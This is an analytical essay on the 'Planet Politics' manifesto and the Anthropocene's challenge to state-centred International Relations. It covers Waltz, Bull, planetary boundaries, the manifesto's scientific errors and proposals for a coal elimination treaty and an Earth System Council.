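# Planet Politics and the Anthropocene Challenge to State-Centred International Relations

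## States, anarchy and the idea of the Anthropocene

International Relations (IR) is the academic study of how states deal with one another, including why they fight, trade, form alliances and make law. Since about 2015 a group of scholars, whose best-known text is the 2016 manifesto "Planet Politics", has argued that a discipline built around states cannot make sense of dangers to the whole Earth, such as climate change and mass extinction. The dispute sets a theory of politics among states, which took its modern form in the 1970s, against the findings of natural scientists who study the Earth as a single system. Those scientists concluded around 2000 that human activity had changed how the system works.

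### Anarchy and self-help

"Anarchy" in IR means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Norway and Sweden live under anarchy in this sense and get along well. Inside a country, a robbery victim can call the police and a court can enforce a contract, but a state under attack has no equivalent authority to call. The companion idea is sovereignty. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is still the standard statement of the state-centred view, took a sovereign state to be one that decides for itself how to cope with its internal and external problems. Such a state may be poor, weak or constrained by its neighbours, and it may sign treaties that limit its choices, but no one else has the standing to decide for it.

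Waltz argued that the parts of a hierarchy, such as a national economy under a government, can specialise because an authority enforces the bargains between them. Under anarchy, specialisation is risky. A state that relies on others for its defence or food may find them unwilling to help when it matters, so every state, large or small, does roughly the same things for itself. Waltz called this condition self-help. Because states all perform the same functions, international systems differ chiefly in the distribution of power, above all in the number of great powers. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, not that they are greedy or that their leaders are wicked.

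Self-help makes cooperation harder even when every state would benefit from it. An insecure state considering a deal has to ask who will gain more, since its partner may use a larger gain to build weapons. It also has to worry about becoming dependent on its partner.

Waltz listed pollution, poverty, population and the proliferation of nuclear weapons as problems that exist at the global level, but observed that their solutions still depended on national policies. He explained this with the economist Alfred Kahn's phrase the "tyranny of small decisions", which describes how a hundred consumers can each make a sensible choice and together produce a result that none of them would have voted for. States are in the same position, and Waltz thought a sharper sense of peril would not free them from it. "Necessities do not create possibilities," he wrote. People look to the strongest states to secure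 the survival of the world, but those states must first secure their own. He did not see world government as a solution either, because states would have reason to fight for control of any agency strong enough to manage the world, and the prospect of one would invite them to prepare for a world civil war. He did accept that a very large state may have so much at stake in the system that it will take on some of the burden of managing it.

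Other theorists found more order in anarchy than Waltz did. Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught at Oxford, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society when they recognise common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules. Five institutions hold that society together:

- the balance of power
- international law
- diplomacy
- war
- the great powers, in their role as managers of the system

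Bull used "institutions" to mean settled habits and practices that serve shared goals, rather than organisations such as the United Nations. He could include war in his list because states have at times used it to enforce law or to stop one power from dominating the rest.

Although many IR scholars reject Waltz, most share a vocabulary of anarchy, sovereignty and the society of states, in which the natural world hardly figures. Waltz includes pollution in a list of problems, and none of Bull's five institutions is concerned with the condition of the Earth. *The Anthropocene rupture in international relations* (Lundborg, 2022) describes a discipline that puts the human subject in the foreground and leaves nature passively in the background. This fairly describes Waltz's and Bull's books, though neither author set out to write about nature.

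### The Earth as one system

Ian Angus recounts in Links' *Has the Anthropocene been canceled?* that during the 1970s and 1980s a growing number of scientists decided they could not understand environmental damage by studying one lake or one region at a time. The resulting field, Earth system science, treats air, oceans, ice, rock, soil and living things as parts of one system, linked by flows of energy and matter. It focuses on feedbacks. For example, warming melts sea ice and exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than the ice did and increases the warming. Such effects can appear far from their cause and long after it.

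In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer put forward the term "Anthropocene" in the newsletter of an international research programme. They proposed that the Holocene, the mild and fairly stable period since the last ice age, had given way to a time in which human activity changes how the Earth as a whole works. This is a stronger claim than that people damage their surroundings, which they have done for millennia. Lundborg quotes a definition from the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues, in which natural and human forces have become intertwined "so that the fate of one determines the fate of the other". Some advocates date the Anthropocene from the start of the Industrial Revolution, around 1750 or 1800, and others from the "Great Acceleration" after 1945, when population, energy use and emissions all began to climb steeply.

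In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues published the planetary boundaries framework, an attempt to measure how far the change has gone. It covers nine Earth-system processes. For each one, researchers choose a measurable variable, estimate the range that maintained Holocene-like conditions, and set a boundary where the risk of leaving those conditions starts to rise. Carbon dioxide is the simplest example. Its concentration was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation, the boundary is 350, and the latest figure is 426.

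Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed, according to Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), published on 21 September 2026. Thompson (2026) reported in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that all seven measures were at their worst recorded values. The count was six in 2023, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. According to Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four processes are now in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are past the boundary but in a zone where risk is lower, though rising. The boundaries for the ozone layer and fine particles in the air have not been crossed. We Don't Have Time's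 *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) adds that only these two have improved over the past decade, and that the global figure for particles can mask unsafe levels in particular regions.

Crossing a boundary raises the risk of catastrophe but does not necessarily trigger one. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, compared it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one. Where to set each boundary depends partly on how much risk people judge tolerable. The framework does not specify who should cut back, by how much or at whose expense, which are the questions states argue about.

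### The geologists' vote

Crutzen and Stoermer had used the language of geology, and geologists have strict rules for naming an epoch. They need a boundary in layers of rock or sediment that dates from the same moment all over the world. A working group set up in 2009 looked for one, and in October 2023 it proposed that the Anthropocene began in the middle of the twentieth century, with plutonium from nuclear weapons tests as a main marker and the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference site.

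The responsible subcommission rejected the proposal in March 2024, by 12 votes to 4. Approval required 60 per cent (IBB-CSIC 2024). The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) endorsed the result on 20 March. IUGS's *The Anthropocene* gives the main objections. Human influence on the environment goes back much further than 1950, to early farming and the colonisation of the Americas. An epoch shorter than one human lifetime fits poorly on a scale whose units span thousands or millions of years. Human influence also began at different times in different places, so no single date can mark its start. Several opponents preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", like the rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere, which needs neither a sharp starting date nor a formal vote.

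The losing side still disputes the vote. Martin Head, a vice-chair of the subcommission, told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that breaches of the statutes put the vote's validity in doubt. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *הקרב על האנתרופוקן מתחדש* that on 1 October 2026 Jürgen Renn and three co-authors called for an independent review and the release of unpublished documents, while scientists involved in the decision maintained that they had followed the rules. The 2024 decision stands, so the Holocene is still the official current epoch.

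The vote against making the Anthropocene a geological epoch has changed little outside geology, because it did not concern whether humans have altered the planet. "Everything we say about the human impact over the planet is true," Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, told Eos. "The problem is calling it an epoch." The IUGS and the ICS (the commission that keeps the geological time scale) called the term "an invaluable descriptor" in the same statement that approved its rejection as an epoch. Philip Gibbard voted against the epoch, but *The Anthropocene as Earth’s natural to unnatural history transition* (Koster, Gibbard and Gibling, 2026), which he co-wrote, identifies the foundation it gives for governing the Earth system as the biggest benefit of Anthropocene thinking.

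In September 2026 Zalasiewicz, Renn and others again proposed 1952 as a fixed start date for the Anthropocene. They argued that if the word covers every human effect on the environment, it can no longer convey how different the recent changes are from earlier ones. Jeong (2026), in *'인류세' 시작은 1952년…인간활동이 지구 대변화 주범이었다*, reports that they want the term to serve as a common language for science, law, policy and education.

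The exact start date of the Anthropocene matters less for IR. Lundborg says the idea is important because it changes how we think about humans and the Earth, whenever the epoch began. That seems right for the core argument, since a state system that cannot control carbon emissions would have the same problem if we were still in the Holocene. But the choice of date is political, because the conquest of the Americas, the steam engine and the hydrogen bomb each imply different culprits. Some critics reject the name altogether and prefer "Capitalocene".

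### The globe and the planet

Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian at the University of Chicago, did the most to bring these findings into the humanities. Chakrabarty's central distinction is between two things both called "the globe". People made the globe of globalisation through empire, trade and technology, and its story centres on them. The globe of global warming is the planet that Earth system scientists study, which existed for billions of years before people and would continue without them. Writers who follow Chakrabarty therefore use "global" for the worldwide network of human dealings and "planetary" for the Earth system, of which humans are one part.

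In *Children of a Modest Star*, Blake and Gilman interpret the COVID-19 pandemic through three histories that Chakrabarty separates: those of the planet, of life on it, and of the human-made globe. The virus spread from Wuhan to Europe and North America within three weeks because of globalisation. It also belongs to the history of life, since it infected cats and other mammals and evolved as it spread. Lockdowns cut carbon dioxide emissions in the first half of 2020 by 8.8 per cent from a year earlier, but they barely affected the long rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, which is part of the planet's history. A health ministry or a trade negotiator deals with the history of globalisation and has little influence over the other two.

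Chakrabarty also saw a difficulty in treating humanity as a whole as the agent, as talk of the Anthropocene does. Nobody has ever experienced being a species, and people can only work out that they belong to one. This leaves it unclear who the "we" is that has changed the climate and is supposed to act on it.

In *From the Global to the Planetary* (Sluga, Macekura and Blake, 2023), the political scientist Jonathan Blake concludes that efforts to deal with climate change keep failing because the problem is planetary while political institutions are national and global. This description is hard to fault, but it is incomplete as an explanation, because Waltz could have accepted the mismatch and still replied that naming a planetary problem does not create a planetary agent. Blake answers by analogy that nation-states grew from the idea of the nation and global governance from the idea of the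 global, so planetary governance should grow from the idea of the planetary. But nation-states also grew out of wars and taxes, and it is not obvious what the planetary equivalent would be.

### The forerunners

The challenge to IR is older than the word Anthropocene, and two books published in 1971 made much of the case. In *This Endangered Planet*, Richard Falk, an international lawyer at Princeton, argued that war, population growth, resource depletion and environmental overload formed one connected emergency, and that a world of sovereign states could not cope with it. If nothing changed, he wrote, a decade of despair would be followed by one of desperation, then one of catastrophe, and in the twenty-first century by an era of annihilation. Harold and Margaret Sprout, also at Princeton, had studied the relation between environment and foreign policy for years. In *Toward a Politics of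 the Planet Earth*, they asked students to see world politics as part of an ecological system, in which governments face rising demands with limited means and money for arms competes with money for repairing the environment. The worry extended beyond radical professors. George Kennan, the diplomat behind the American strategy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1970 that "the entire ecology of the planet is not arranged in national compartments", and proposed an international watchdog with its own patrol vessels.

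Most of this faded within a few years. Stephen Macekura, the historian in the 2023 conversation with Blake, attributes the timing partly to decolonisation. In 1974 developing countries were demanding a New International Economic Order that would give them firm control over their own territory and resources, and planetary schemes seemed to threaten the sovereignty many of them had only just won. Blake blames the planetary thinkers of the time for wanting to work through the United Nations, which answers to its member states. Theorists of the state system knew these arguments. Bull discussed Falk's proposals at some length in 1977, and Waltz had calls for global solutions to global problems in mind when he wrote two years later that necessities do not create possibilities.

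## The manifesto's case against state-centred thinking

IR scholars returned in October 2015 to the questions that Falk and the Sprouts had raised in 1971. Millennium (2015), a journal of international studies, invited scholars to a conference at the London School of Economics on "Failure and Denial in World Politics", with Bruno Latour, the French philosopher of science, as keynote speaker. In the call for papers, which appears in Progressive Geographies' *2015 Millennium Conference, LSE, 17-18 October 2015* (2015), the organisers listed climate change first among failures that included financial collapse and nuclear proliferation. They complained that the discipline had hardly theorised failure and denial.

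The journal published papers from the conference in June 2016, among them the manifesto by Burke, Fishel and colleagues (2016), *Planet Politics*. Its five authors, Anthony Burke, Stefanie Fishel, Audra Mitchell, Simon Dalby and Daniel Levine, had all worked on security and the environment before. Burke recalled a year later, in the online forum *Can world politics save planet Earth?* (2017), that they wrote it out of alarm at the ecological crisis and at the failure of political leaders to see it and act. They chose the form of a manifesto to shock their colleagues, and ended with the line "Animals of the world, unite!" In a footnote they conceded that this style had kept them from setting out the discipline's weaknesses patiently. Readers therefore have to piece the argument together, and it runs roughly as follows:

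1. Human activity and nature now form one system. (Partly empirical, partly conceptual.)
2. The gravest dangers in that system arise from ordinary production and consumption, not from clashes between states. (Empirical, with a judgement about which dangers are gravest.)
3. Diplomacy runs on consensus and on bargaining between national interests. (Empirical.)
4. Realism, liberalism and constructivism, the main schools of IR, all take that bargaining as their subject. (A claim about scholarship, so also empirical.)
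5. Other species and ecosystems matter in their own right, and governments may not bargain their survival away. (Moral.)
6. Therefore both the institutions and the discipline miss the danger.

The moral premise is scattered through the text, but it is important to the argument. Without it, people would still have selfish reasons to protect the biosphere, but no reason to give dolphins or coral reefs a standing of their own in world politics, which "Planet Politics" also calls for.

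### Social nature

Burke and colleagues use the term "social nature", taken from an earlier book by Dalby, for the idea of a single system. They argue that modern politics inherited from Descartes the assumption that people are separate from nature, so social life goes on regardless of the biosphere and the environment exists to serve it. In the Anthropocene, human activity and nature have become so bound together that they are "existentially indistinguishable".

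Much of the manifesto's case is observation. Farming and forest clearance have given most of the fertile land new mixtures of species, and plastic waste is forming a new kind of sediment on beaches. Even small decisions, such as which plants to call invasive or where to put a nature reserve, affect which species will be around to adapt as the climate changes. How people and other species adapt will in turn affect the climate. The manifesto concludes that the world economy is now a geological force, and that "who decides how nature is to be remade" is a question about democracy.

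The concept is harder to defend when it moves from saying that humans and nature interact to saying that they are the same thing. Climate scientists attribute warming to human emissions by running models with and without those emissions and comparing the results with the temperature record. They could not do this if human and natural causes were indistinguishable. Burke took a more careful position in *Can world politics save planet Earth?*, writing that ecological change is both affected by human will and independent of it. In the same forum, Shannon Brincat, a political theorist who welcomed the manifesto, objected that its call to put nature first keeps the division between humans and nature and only reverses their ranking.

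The argument works without the stronger claim. If politics and the Earth system heavily affect each other, a theory that treats the natural world as unchanging will leave out something important. Whether that is a defect depends on the theory's purpose. Waltz wanted to explain why great powers balance against each other, and he could do that without considering the Earth system.

### Dangers without an enemy

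In Waltz's theory, states fear one another. Burke and colleagues reply that the worst dangers of this century do not come from an enemy. They compare nuclear winter, the cold and famine that would follow a nuclear war, with the extinctions that Earth system scientists foresee. A nuclear winter would overtake the planet within hours and months, while the extinctions would play out over decades and centuries. Burke and colleagues consider the extinctions more probable, because they result from everyday life in industrial societies. Coal, most of it burned without hostile intent, produced 43 per cent of global emissions in 2013.

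Most emissions clearly come from everyday activity. The ranking of ecological collapse against nuclear war is less certain, since "Planet Politics" gives no estimate of the chance of nuclear war to compare with the chance of ecological collapse. Ordinary production is also hard to separate from rivalry between states, because states have often industrialised in order to arm.

Planet Politics gives more evidence for its charge against diplomacy. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, setting emission targets for a group of mostly rich countries, but it did not enter into force until 2005, and global emissions had risen by 40 per cent by 2009. At Paris in 2015, governments offered voluntary national pledges and acknowledged in the adopted text that these would not keep warming below 2°C. Planet Politics blames this partly on the rule of consensus, which gives great influence to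 any state that wants delay. It adds that scientists, civil society and indigenous peoples remain at the margins of the talks, that separate bodies handle environmental, economic and security matters, and that other species have no standing. It does credit France, the United States and China with saving the Paris meeting from complete failure.

"Planet Politics" gives a fair account of the climate talks, but it mistakenly calls the climate treaties the "sole treaty bulwark" against mass extinction, overlooking the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every state has joined since 1992.

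"Planet Politics" is less fair to India. In 2014 India's environment minister asked for "equitable carbon space" for developing countries, and the manifesto treats this as a sign of arrogance, as if states could divide the atmosphere like territory. It says the biosphere "cannot be traded, divided or bargained away". Yet it also accepts a limit of about 500 gigatonnes of carbon, and any limit raises the question of who may emit what remains. It answers that no space remains, but governments would still have to bargain over who stops first and who pays for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The refusal to bargain is a moral position that does not follow from atmospheric chemistry. The manifesto partly concedes this near the end, where it denies that scientific findings have only one possible political reading.

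*Planet Politics* infers that diplomacy cannot succeed from its failure so far, which is a weak inference. The manifesto sets ozone depletion aside as a problem that ordinary treaties could manage, because its causes were easy to locate. Its complaint therefore applies only to problems whose causes run through the whole economy, and for those the economy may be a bigger obstacle than the state. The manifesto acknowledges this in the line "we do not have a coal problem, we have a capitalism problem", but it never works out how much of the blame belongs to capitalism and how much to the state.

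The other weak inference is about scale. Burke and colleagues want an "isomorphism", or matching of form, between the planetary scale of Earth system science and the scale of ethics and politics. But a planetary problem does not always need a planetary remedy. Governments protected the ozone layer by agreeing on limits and then regulating producers and users of certain chemicals within their own borders.

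### Seeing the problem and solving it

Burke and colleagues use "International Relations" to mean both a field of knowledge and a global system of institutions, and they argue that both are failing the planet. This combines the claim that IR scholars cannot see the problem with the claim that states cannot solve it, though the two claims need different evidence.

Planet Politics directs its criticism of scholars at the discipline's three dominant schools. Realists such as Waltz study power. Liberals study how trade, law and international organisations help states cooperate, and constructivists study how shared ideas shape what states want. Planet Politics argues that all three accept Bull's five institutions as the basic parts of world politics and treat human conflict as if it happened at a distance from nature. It adds that feminist scholars have long questioned the state but still write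 mostly about people.

The charge of state-centred thinking is too broad as it stands. Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden agree in their hostile reply, *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR*, that the discipline is ill equipped for the ecological crisis, but they point out that "state-centred" describes realism much better than it describes the liberal writers who spent the 1990s designing forms of global governance.

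Burke and colleagues also explain the blindness historically. IR took shape under the threat of nuclear war, when open-ended moral argument seemed too dangerous, so the discipline confined itself to technical, supposedly value-free knowledge. Rising consumption helped win public consent for this, then deepened the ecological crisis. They introduce the idea with "we suspect" and support it with social theorists such as Herbert Marcuse rather than any history of the discipline. Showing that IR scholars avoided ecology for this reason would take a good deal of archival work.

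The accusation against states rests on the record of treaties and emissions, and it could be true even if IR scholars had overlooked nothing. Waltz knew in 1979 that pollution was a global problem, and he explained why states would handle it badly. Fishel conceded something similar in *Can world politics save planet Earth?*, where she separated weak institutions from what she called "disciplinary myopia". She wrote that the institutional weaknesses are often not so different from others that IR has grappled with, and she traced them to sovereignty and self-help, which are Waltz's own concepts. States can also act without any new theory of world politics, as they did on the ozone layer in 1987, more than a decade before Crutzen and Stoermer put the Anthropocene into print.

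The manifesto's argument is weakest where it moves from the blindness of scholars to the failures of states, because it assumes that governments act badly when they misunderstand the world. Its own evidence suggests otherwise. *Planet Politics* cites American national security documents that echo the scientists' warnings, and a 2007 judgement by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that unchecked climate change would be catastrophic "on the level of nuclear war".

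Burke's introduction to the 2017 forum has the same difficulty. It lists earlier disasters, including the 1919 peace settlement, the nuclear arms race, Vietnam, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the chaos in Iraq. In each case, by Burke's own account, somebody had warned the people in charge, but they did not act on the warning. Another contributor doubted that people would cooperate if enough of them knew the facts, and observed that scarcity and uncertainty more commonly lead to xenophobia.

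### Harrington's companion argument

Cameron Harrington's *The Ends of the World* (2016), printed directly before the manifesto in the same issue, makes a similar case in a calmer tone and with more evidence about the discipline. Harrington found that only one abstract explicitly mentioned the Anthropocene among over 6,000 presentations at the 2015 convention of the International Studies Association, the largest annual event in IR. This is a crude test, since a scholar can study emissions without using the term. A survey Harrington cites is stronger evidence. Its respondents ranked climate change as the most important foreign policy issue of the next ten years, but only 2.44 per cent of the 3,977 scholars surveyed gave the environment as their main area of research.

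Harrington also notes that IR had not ignored nature altogether. In 1983 Richard Ullman argued that governments endangered themselves by defining national security in military terms alone. In the 1990s writers such as Robert Kaplan warned that scarcity and environmental decay would bring wars and the collapse of order. Scholars made some room for this work because it was about conflict and still treated the state as the thing to be protected. Harrington objects that they treated the environment as a resource to fight over or a problem to manage, and continued to see the world as a stage for human affairs. Harrington calls this "Holocene thinking". This charge is more precise than saying that IR ignored nature, and easier to test, because one can check how a given book or article treats the environment.

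The "ends" in Harrington's title are three:

- the end of the stable Holocene world in which the discipline grew up
- the end of nature as something separate from people
- the possible end of a great many living things in a mass extinction

Harrington is more careful than the manifesto about the relation between nature and society, writing that they are neither the same nor wholly different. Scholars who follow this idea study how microbes, terrain or automated trading programs affect war and trade, since these can change what people are able to do without anyone intending it.

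Harrington's most useful addition is to question whether anyone can act on the scale required. Planet Politics calls for a global political project and assumes that something could carry it out. Harrington notes that politicians struggle to plan for a century, let alone for millennia, and that the causes of extinction interact in ways nobody can fully predict. People may therefore be responsible for extinctions that they did not intend and cannot stop. Harrington describes only a few practical steps, all modest. One is the Svalbard seed vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which opened in 2008 with room for 4.5 million seed samples. Within seven years, the civil war in Syria had led a seed bank there to ask for 130 of its 325 boxes back. Norway built and owns the vault, so the example also shows a state acting for the distant future.

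Harrington thinks IR can continue with war, security and the effects of anarchy at its centre, provided that scholars study how changes in the Earth system affect them. Harrington also allows that IR might take up only some parts of the subject and leave the rest to other disciplines. This argument makes a much weaker claim about states than the manifesto does, and it would hold even if governments turned out to be able to solve the problem.

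### The manifesto's science

Burke and colleagues make several mistakes in describing the findings of Earth system scientists. These mistakes are more embarrassing than they would be in another polemic, because Burke and colleagues accuse IR of ignoring those findings.

The worst factual error in *Planet Politics* is about extinction. *Planet Politics* states that 52 per cent of species "had gone extinct between 1970 and 2010", and cites WWF, the conservation organisation. But the 52 per cent in WWF's *Living Planet Report 2014* is a decline in the population sizes of vertebrate species. It comes from the Living Planet Index, which averages proportional changes across the populations that researchers have tracked.

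In a simplified example, one population of 10,000 animals holds steady while another falls from 100 to 23. The index uses a geometric mean, so it multiplies the two ratios, 1 and 0.23, and takes the square root. The result is 0.48, a fall of 52 per cent, even though fewer than one animal in a hundred has been lost and neither species is extinct. For the same reason, the manifesto's opening claim that half the Earth's wild animals have disappeared is also wrong.

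The mistake was avoidable, because Dell'Amore (2014) explained what the figure meant in *Has Half of World's Wildlife Been Lost in Past 40 Years?*, within days of its release. The manifesto also contradicts it by reporting that at least 617 vertebrate species have gone extinct in the wild since 1500. Reason's *Populations of Vertebrate Species Down 52 Percent Since 1970* puts the number of vertebrate species described worldwide at 62,839, so the loss comes to about 1 per cent in five centuries. The index covered only 3,038 of those species. Another 2014 study found an average decline among land vertebrates of 25 per cent since 1500, compared with the index's 39 per cent since 1970.

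The trend is still not reassuring. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that the latest index shows an average fall of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022, though she warns that the index does not measure the number of species lost.

According to the manifesto, a major study predicted that ocean acidification, overfishing and other pressures could lead to the extinction of all marine fish species by 2048. The study, which Boris Worm and colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, projected the collapse of species that people catch. It counted a species as collapsed once the catch fell below a tenth of its recorded maximum, and it extended the trend to estimate that every fished species would collapse by 2048. A collapsed fishery still has fish in it. The projection also assumed that fishing would continue as before. In 2009 Worm and Ray Hilborn, a leading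 critic of the projection, reported with others that fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems.

The published manifesto's opening goes further and raises the possible extinction of all marine life by mid-century. The preprint of *Planet Politics* on the authors' website refers in that passage to the collapse of major fisheries, which is much closer to the study, but it still mentions the extinction of all fish a few pages later. Harrington repeats the 2048 claim.

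"Planet Politics" also names the wrong planetary boundaries. It says that a 2009 study found three had been crossed: climate change, ocean acidification and ozone depletion. The three that Rockström and colleagues reported that year were climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. Ocean acidification crossed its boundary only in 2025, and ozone depletion is still within its own. The error about ozone is odd, because the manifesto elsewhere treats ozone depletion as a problem that treaties can manage. The manifesto adds biosphere integrity from a 2015 study to make four, which happens to match the number of crossed boundaries in that study, though they were not the same four.

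The manifesto's timing is most wrong on sea level. It mentions worst-case scenarios of 2 to 2.5 metres of rise by 2040, but scientists have discussed rises of about that size as extreme possibilities for 2100. The sea is now rising by roughly 4 millimetres a year, which would add about a tenth of a metre between 2016 and 2040. The manifesto also attributes a rise of 7 metres to the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet in one passage and of an "Arctic ice sheet" in another. Seven metres is about what the Greenland ice sheet would add, and Antarctica holds enough ice for more than 50. Harrington gives a figure of more than 70 metres for Greenland and Antarctica together, which is a little high but roughly right, and places the flooding of great coastal cities within a span of 2,000 years.

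The argument still holds after these corrections, but it is less urgent. The claim that people are changing the Earth system dangerously does not depend on the wrong figures, and the evidence for it has grown since 2016, with seven planetary boundaries now crossed. The moral premise and the descriptions of diplomacy and the discipline do not depend on those figures either.

The corrections undercut the suggestion in "Planet Politics" that life on Earth is itself at stake. Life has survived five mass extinctions, the last of which killed about three quarters of all species. The corrections also weaken the case for treating the crisis as too urgent for ordinary politics, although the emissions that commit the world to higher seas are happening now. But a slow danger fits the complaint about diplomacy better than a sudden one. A government that faces an election every four or five years has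 an obvious reason to prepare for a flood expected in 2040, and much less reason to pay to protect a coastline that will go under in 2300.

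## New institutions for the planet

Institutions can partly correct for this short-sightedness by giving power to people responsible for a goal other than winning the next election, as central bankers are for controlling inflation. Burke and Fishel have spent much of the past decade designing such institutions for the biosphere, with seats for ecosystems as well as states. Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, would keep national governments but put bodies of experts above them on a few planetary matters. Both pairs explain who should decide more clearly than they explain what happens when a large state refuses to comply.

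### A treaty against coal

In 2016 Burke and colleagues proposed a Coal Convention that would ban mining and burning coal, modelled on the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. They argued for it on health as well as climate grounds, citing estimates that coal pollution kills 22,300 people a year in Europe, 13,000 in the United States and at least 80,000 in India. They also thought a convention would let states close their mines without fear of free riders, meaning countries that keep burning coal while others pay to stop.

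Such a treaty would be harder to achieve than the comparison with weapons suggests. Few armies relied on chemical weapons when governments agreed to ban them in 1993. Coal still accounts for about a third of the world's energy production, and Lee (2025), in *One-Third of Coal Could Be Phased Out By 2030*, puts its share of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 at 41 per cent. Countries can also free-ride by declining to join a treaty.

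Burke and Fishel (2020), in *A coal elimination treaty 2030*, dropped the weapons model, arguing that the laws of war fit badly with harm from ordinary energy systems. They turned to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties phase out listed substances and revise the list as the science changes. Under the protocol, a committee hears complaints that a party has broken its promises. The proposed coal treaty would end the production, sale and burning of coal by 2030, with a few extra years for the coking coal used in steelmaking. A fund raised from taxes on fossil fuels would help developing countries pay for clean power and support miners who lose their jobs.

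Burke and Fishel were wary of giving developing countries a later deadline, although environmental law has long included the principle that rich countries should do more. China and India together produced 35 per cent of global carbon dioxide emissions, so a delay for those two would undo much of the treaty's effect.

They considered three ways for states to adopt the treaty:

- **As a protocol to the UN climate convention.** Its members have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus and a single state can block the text.
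- **Through the World Health Organization (WHO).** Two thirds of its assembly can adopt a convention, and in 2003 it produced one on tobacco.
- **Through a conference called by the UN General Assembly.** This is how 122 states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017.

Burke and Fishel lean towards the General Assembly, where willing states can begin without the others. They accept that none of these routes binds a state that stays out, and rely on a growing stigma to move investors first and reluctant governments later. They count about 70 states that might vote for the treaty, but they report in the same article that the 70 countries promising stronger climate pledges in 2019 produced just 6.8 per cent of global emissions. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging either, since no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, which has been in force since 2021. Burke and Fishel also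 leave out one of the Montreal Protocol's stronger measures, a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement.

The 2030 deadline now looks out of reach. Lee reports that coal emissions rose by 0.9 per cent in 2024, mostly because of growth in China, India and Southeast Asia. The Planet Politics Institute's *Coal Elimination Treaty* campaign, which Burke and Fishel's proposal inspired, still argues that the existing alliance of governments against coal is voluntary and too slow, while a treaty on all fossil fuels may be too ambitious to conclude quickly. Some governments nevertheless met at Santa Marta in Colombia in April 2026 to discuss moving away from all fossil fuels, without China, Russia or the United States. Colombia's environment minister reportedly said that the big producers and consumers had not shown the right spirit to be invited. A lawyer quoted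 in the International Bar Association's *Climate's coalition of the willing* said that, without those countries or any binding obligations, the coalition's value would depend on its results and on whether others joined.

### The Earth System Council

The manifesto's other institutional ideas were less detailed. Burke and colleagues suggested that major ecosystems such as the Amazon basin, the Arctic and the Pacific Ocean could have the status of nations in the UN General Assembly. They also wanted an Earth System Council, comparable to the Security Council, in which Earth system scientists, ecosystems, groups of species and states would decide by majority vote. They did not say how many seats there would be or who would choose an ocean's representative. A seat in the General Assembly would give an ecosystem a voice but limited power, because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

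The details came later. Burke and Fishel (2020), in *Across Species and Borders*, added 15 regional assemblies beneath the Council, with places for states, indigenous communities and "proxy guardians" for nature. The fullest version is from November 2024, when Celermajer, Burke and colleagues, in *Institutionalising Multispecies Justice*, described what they call Ecoregion Assemblies. (Fishel is one of the seven co-authors.) Each assembly would have three kinds of members:

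- delegates of governments with territory in the region
- representatives of Indigenous landowners
- a substantial number of elected proxies for other living things, who would campaign on their knowledge of nature and their record of defending it

An assembly would need 65 per cent of the votes to act, so one government could not block the others. At first, its resolutions would only guide member states. Later, governments would pool their powers over environmental law, as members of the European Union have done, and the assembly would legislate for the region.

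Each of the 15 assemblies would send one ambassador to the Earth System Council, alongside ten ambassadors from UN member states. The Council's resolutions would bind every state, but the 2024 plan does not specify a voting rule for it. With a simple majority of 13, the 15 ecoregion ambassadors could outvote all ten states. Under the assemblies' 65 per cent rule, a resolution would need 17 votes, so the ecoregion ambassadors would need the support of at least two states. The 2024 plan also removes the seats that the 2016 sketch gave to scientists.

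The Council would not impose sanctions or use force against a state that defied it. It could refer severe cases to the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto. Any of these five could also prevent the Council from being created, because it needs a new article in the UN Charter, and Charter amendments require ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five. Celermajer and colleagues themselves doubt that a Council made up only of states would work, because they think extractive industries would capture it. The Council's value therefore depends on 15 new assemblies succeeding first.

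It is hard to see how some of those assemblies would work. One would cover South Asia and Northeast Asia, presumably including both India and China, and it is unclear who would run free elections for nature's proxies in China. Antarctica has no permanent residents to vote and no Indigenous people. Because only states with territory in a region could join its assembly, Antarctica's would be left to the seven countries that claim territory there, and most of the world does not recognise those claims.

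Celermajer and colleagues say the idea is less fantastic than it seems. They point to the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which has worked across borders since 1977, and to a proposed conservation corridor from the Andes to the Atlantic, which would cover 2.7 million square kilometres and 2,003 Indigenous territories. The corridor has support from 400 Indigenous groups and from officials in all nine countries concerned, though military and extractive interests oppose it. But the Inuit council represents people rather than ecosystems, and the corridor is still a proposal, so neither shows that governments would obey binding votes cast on behalf of ecosystems.

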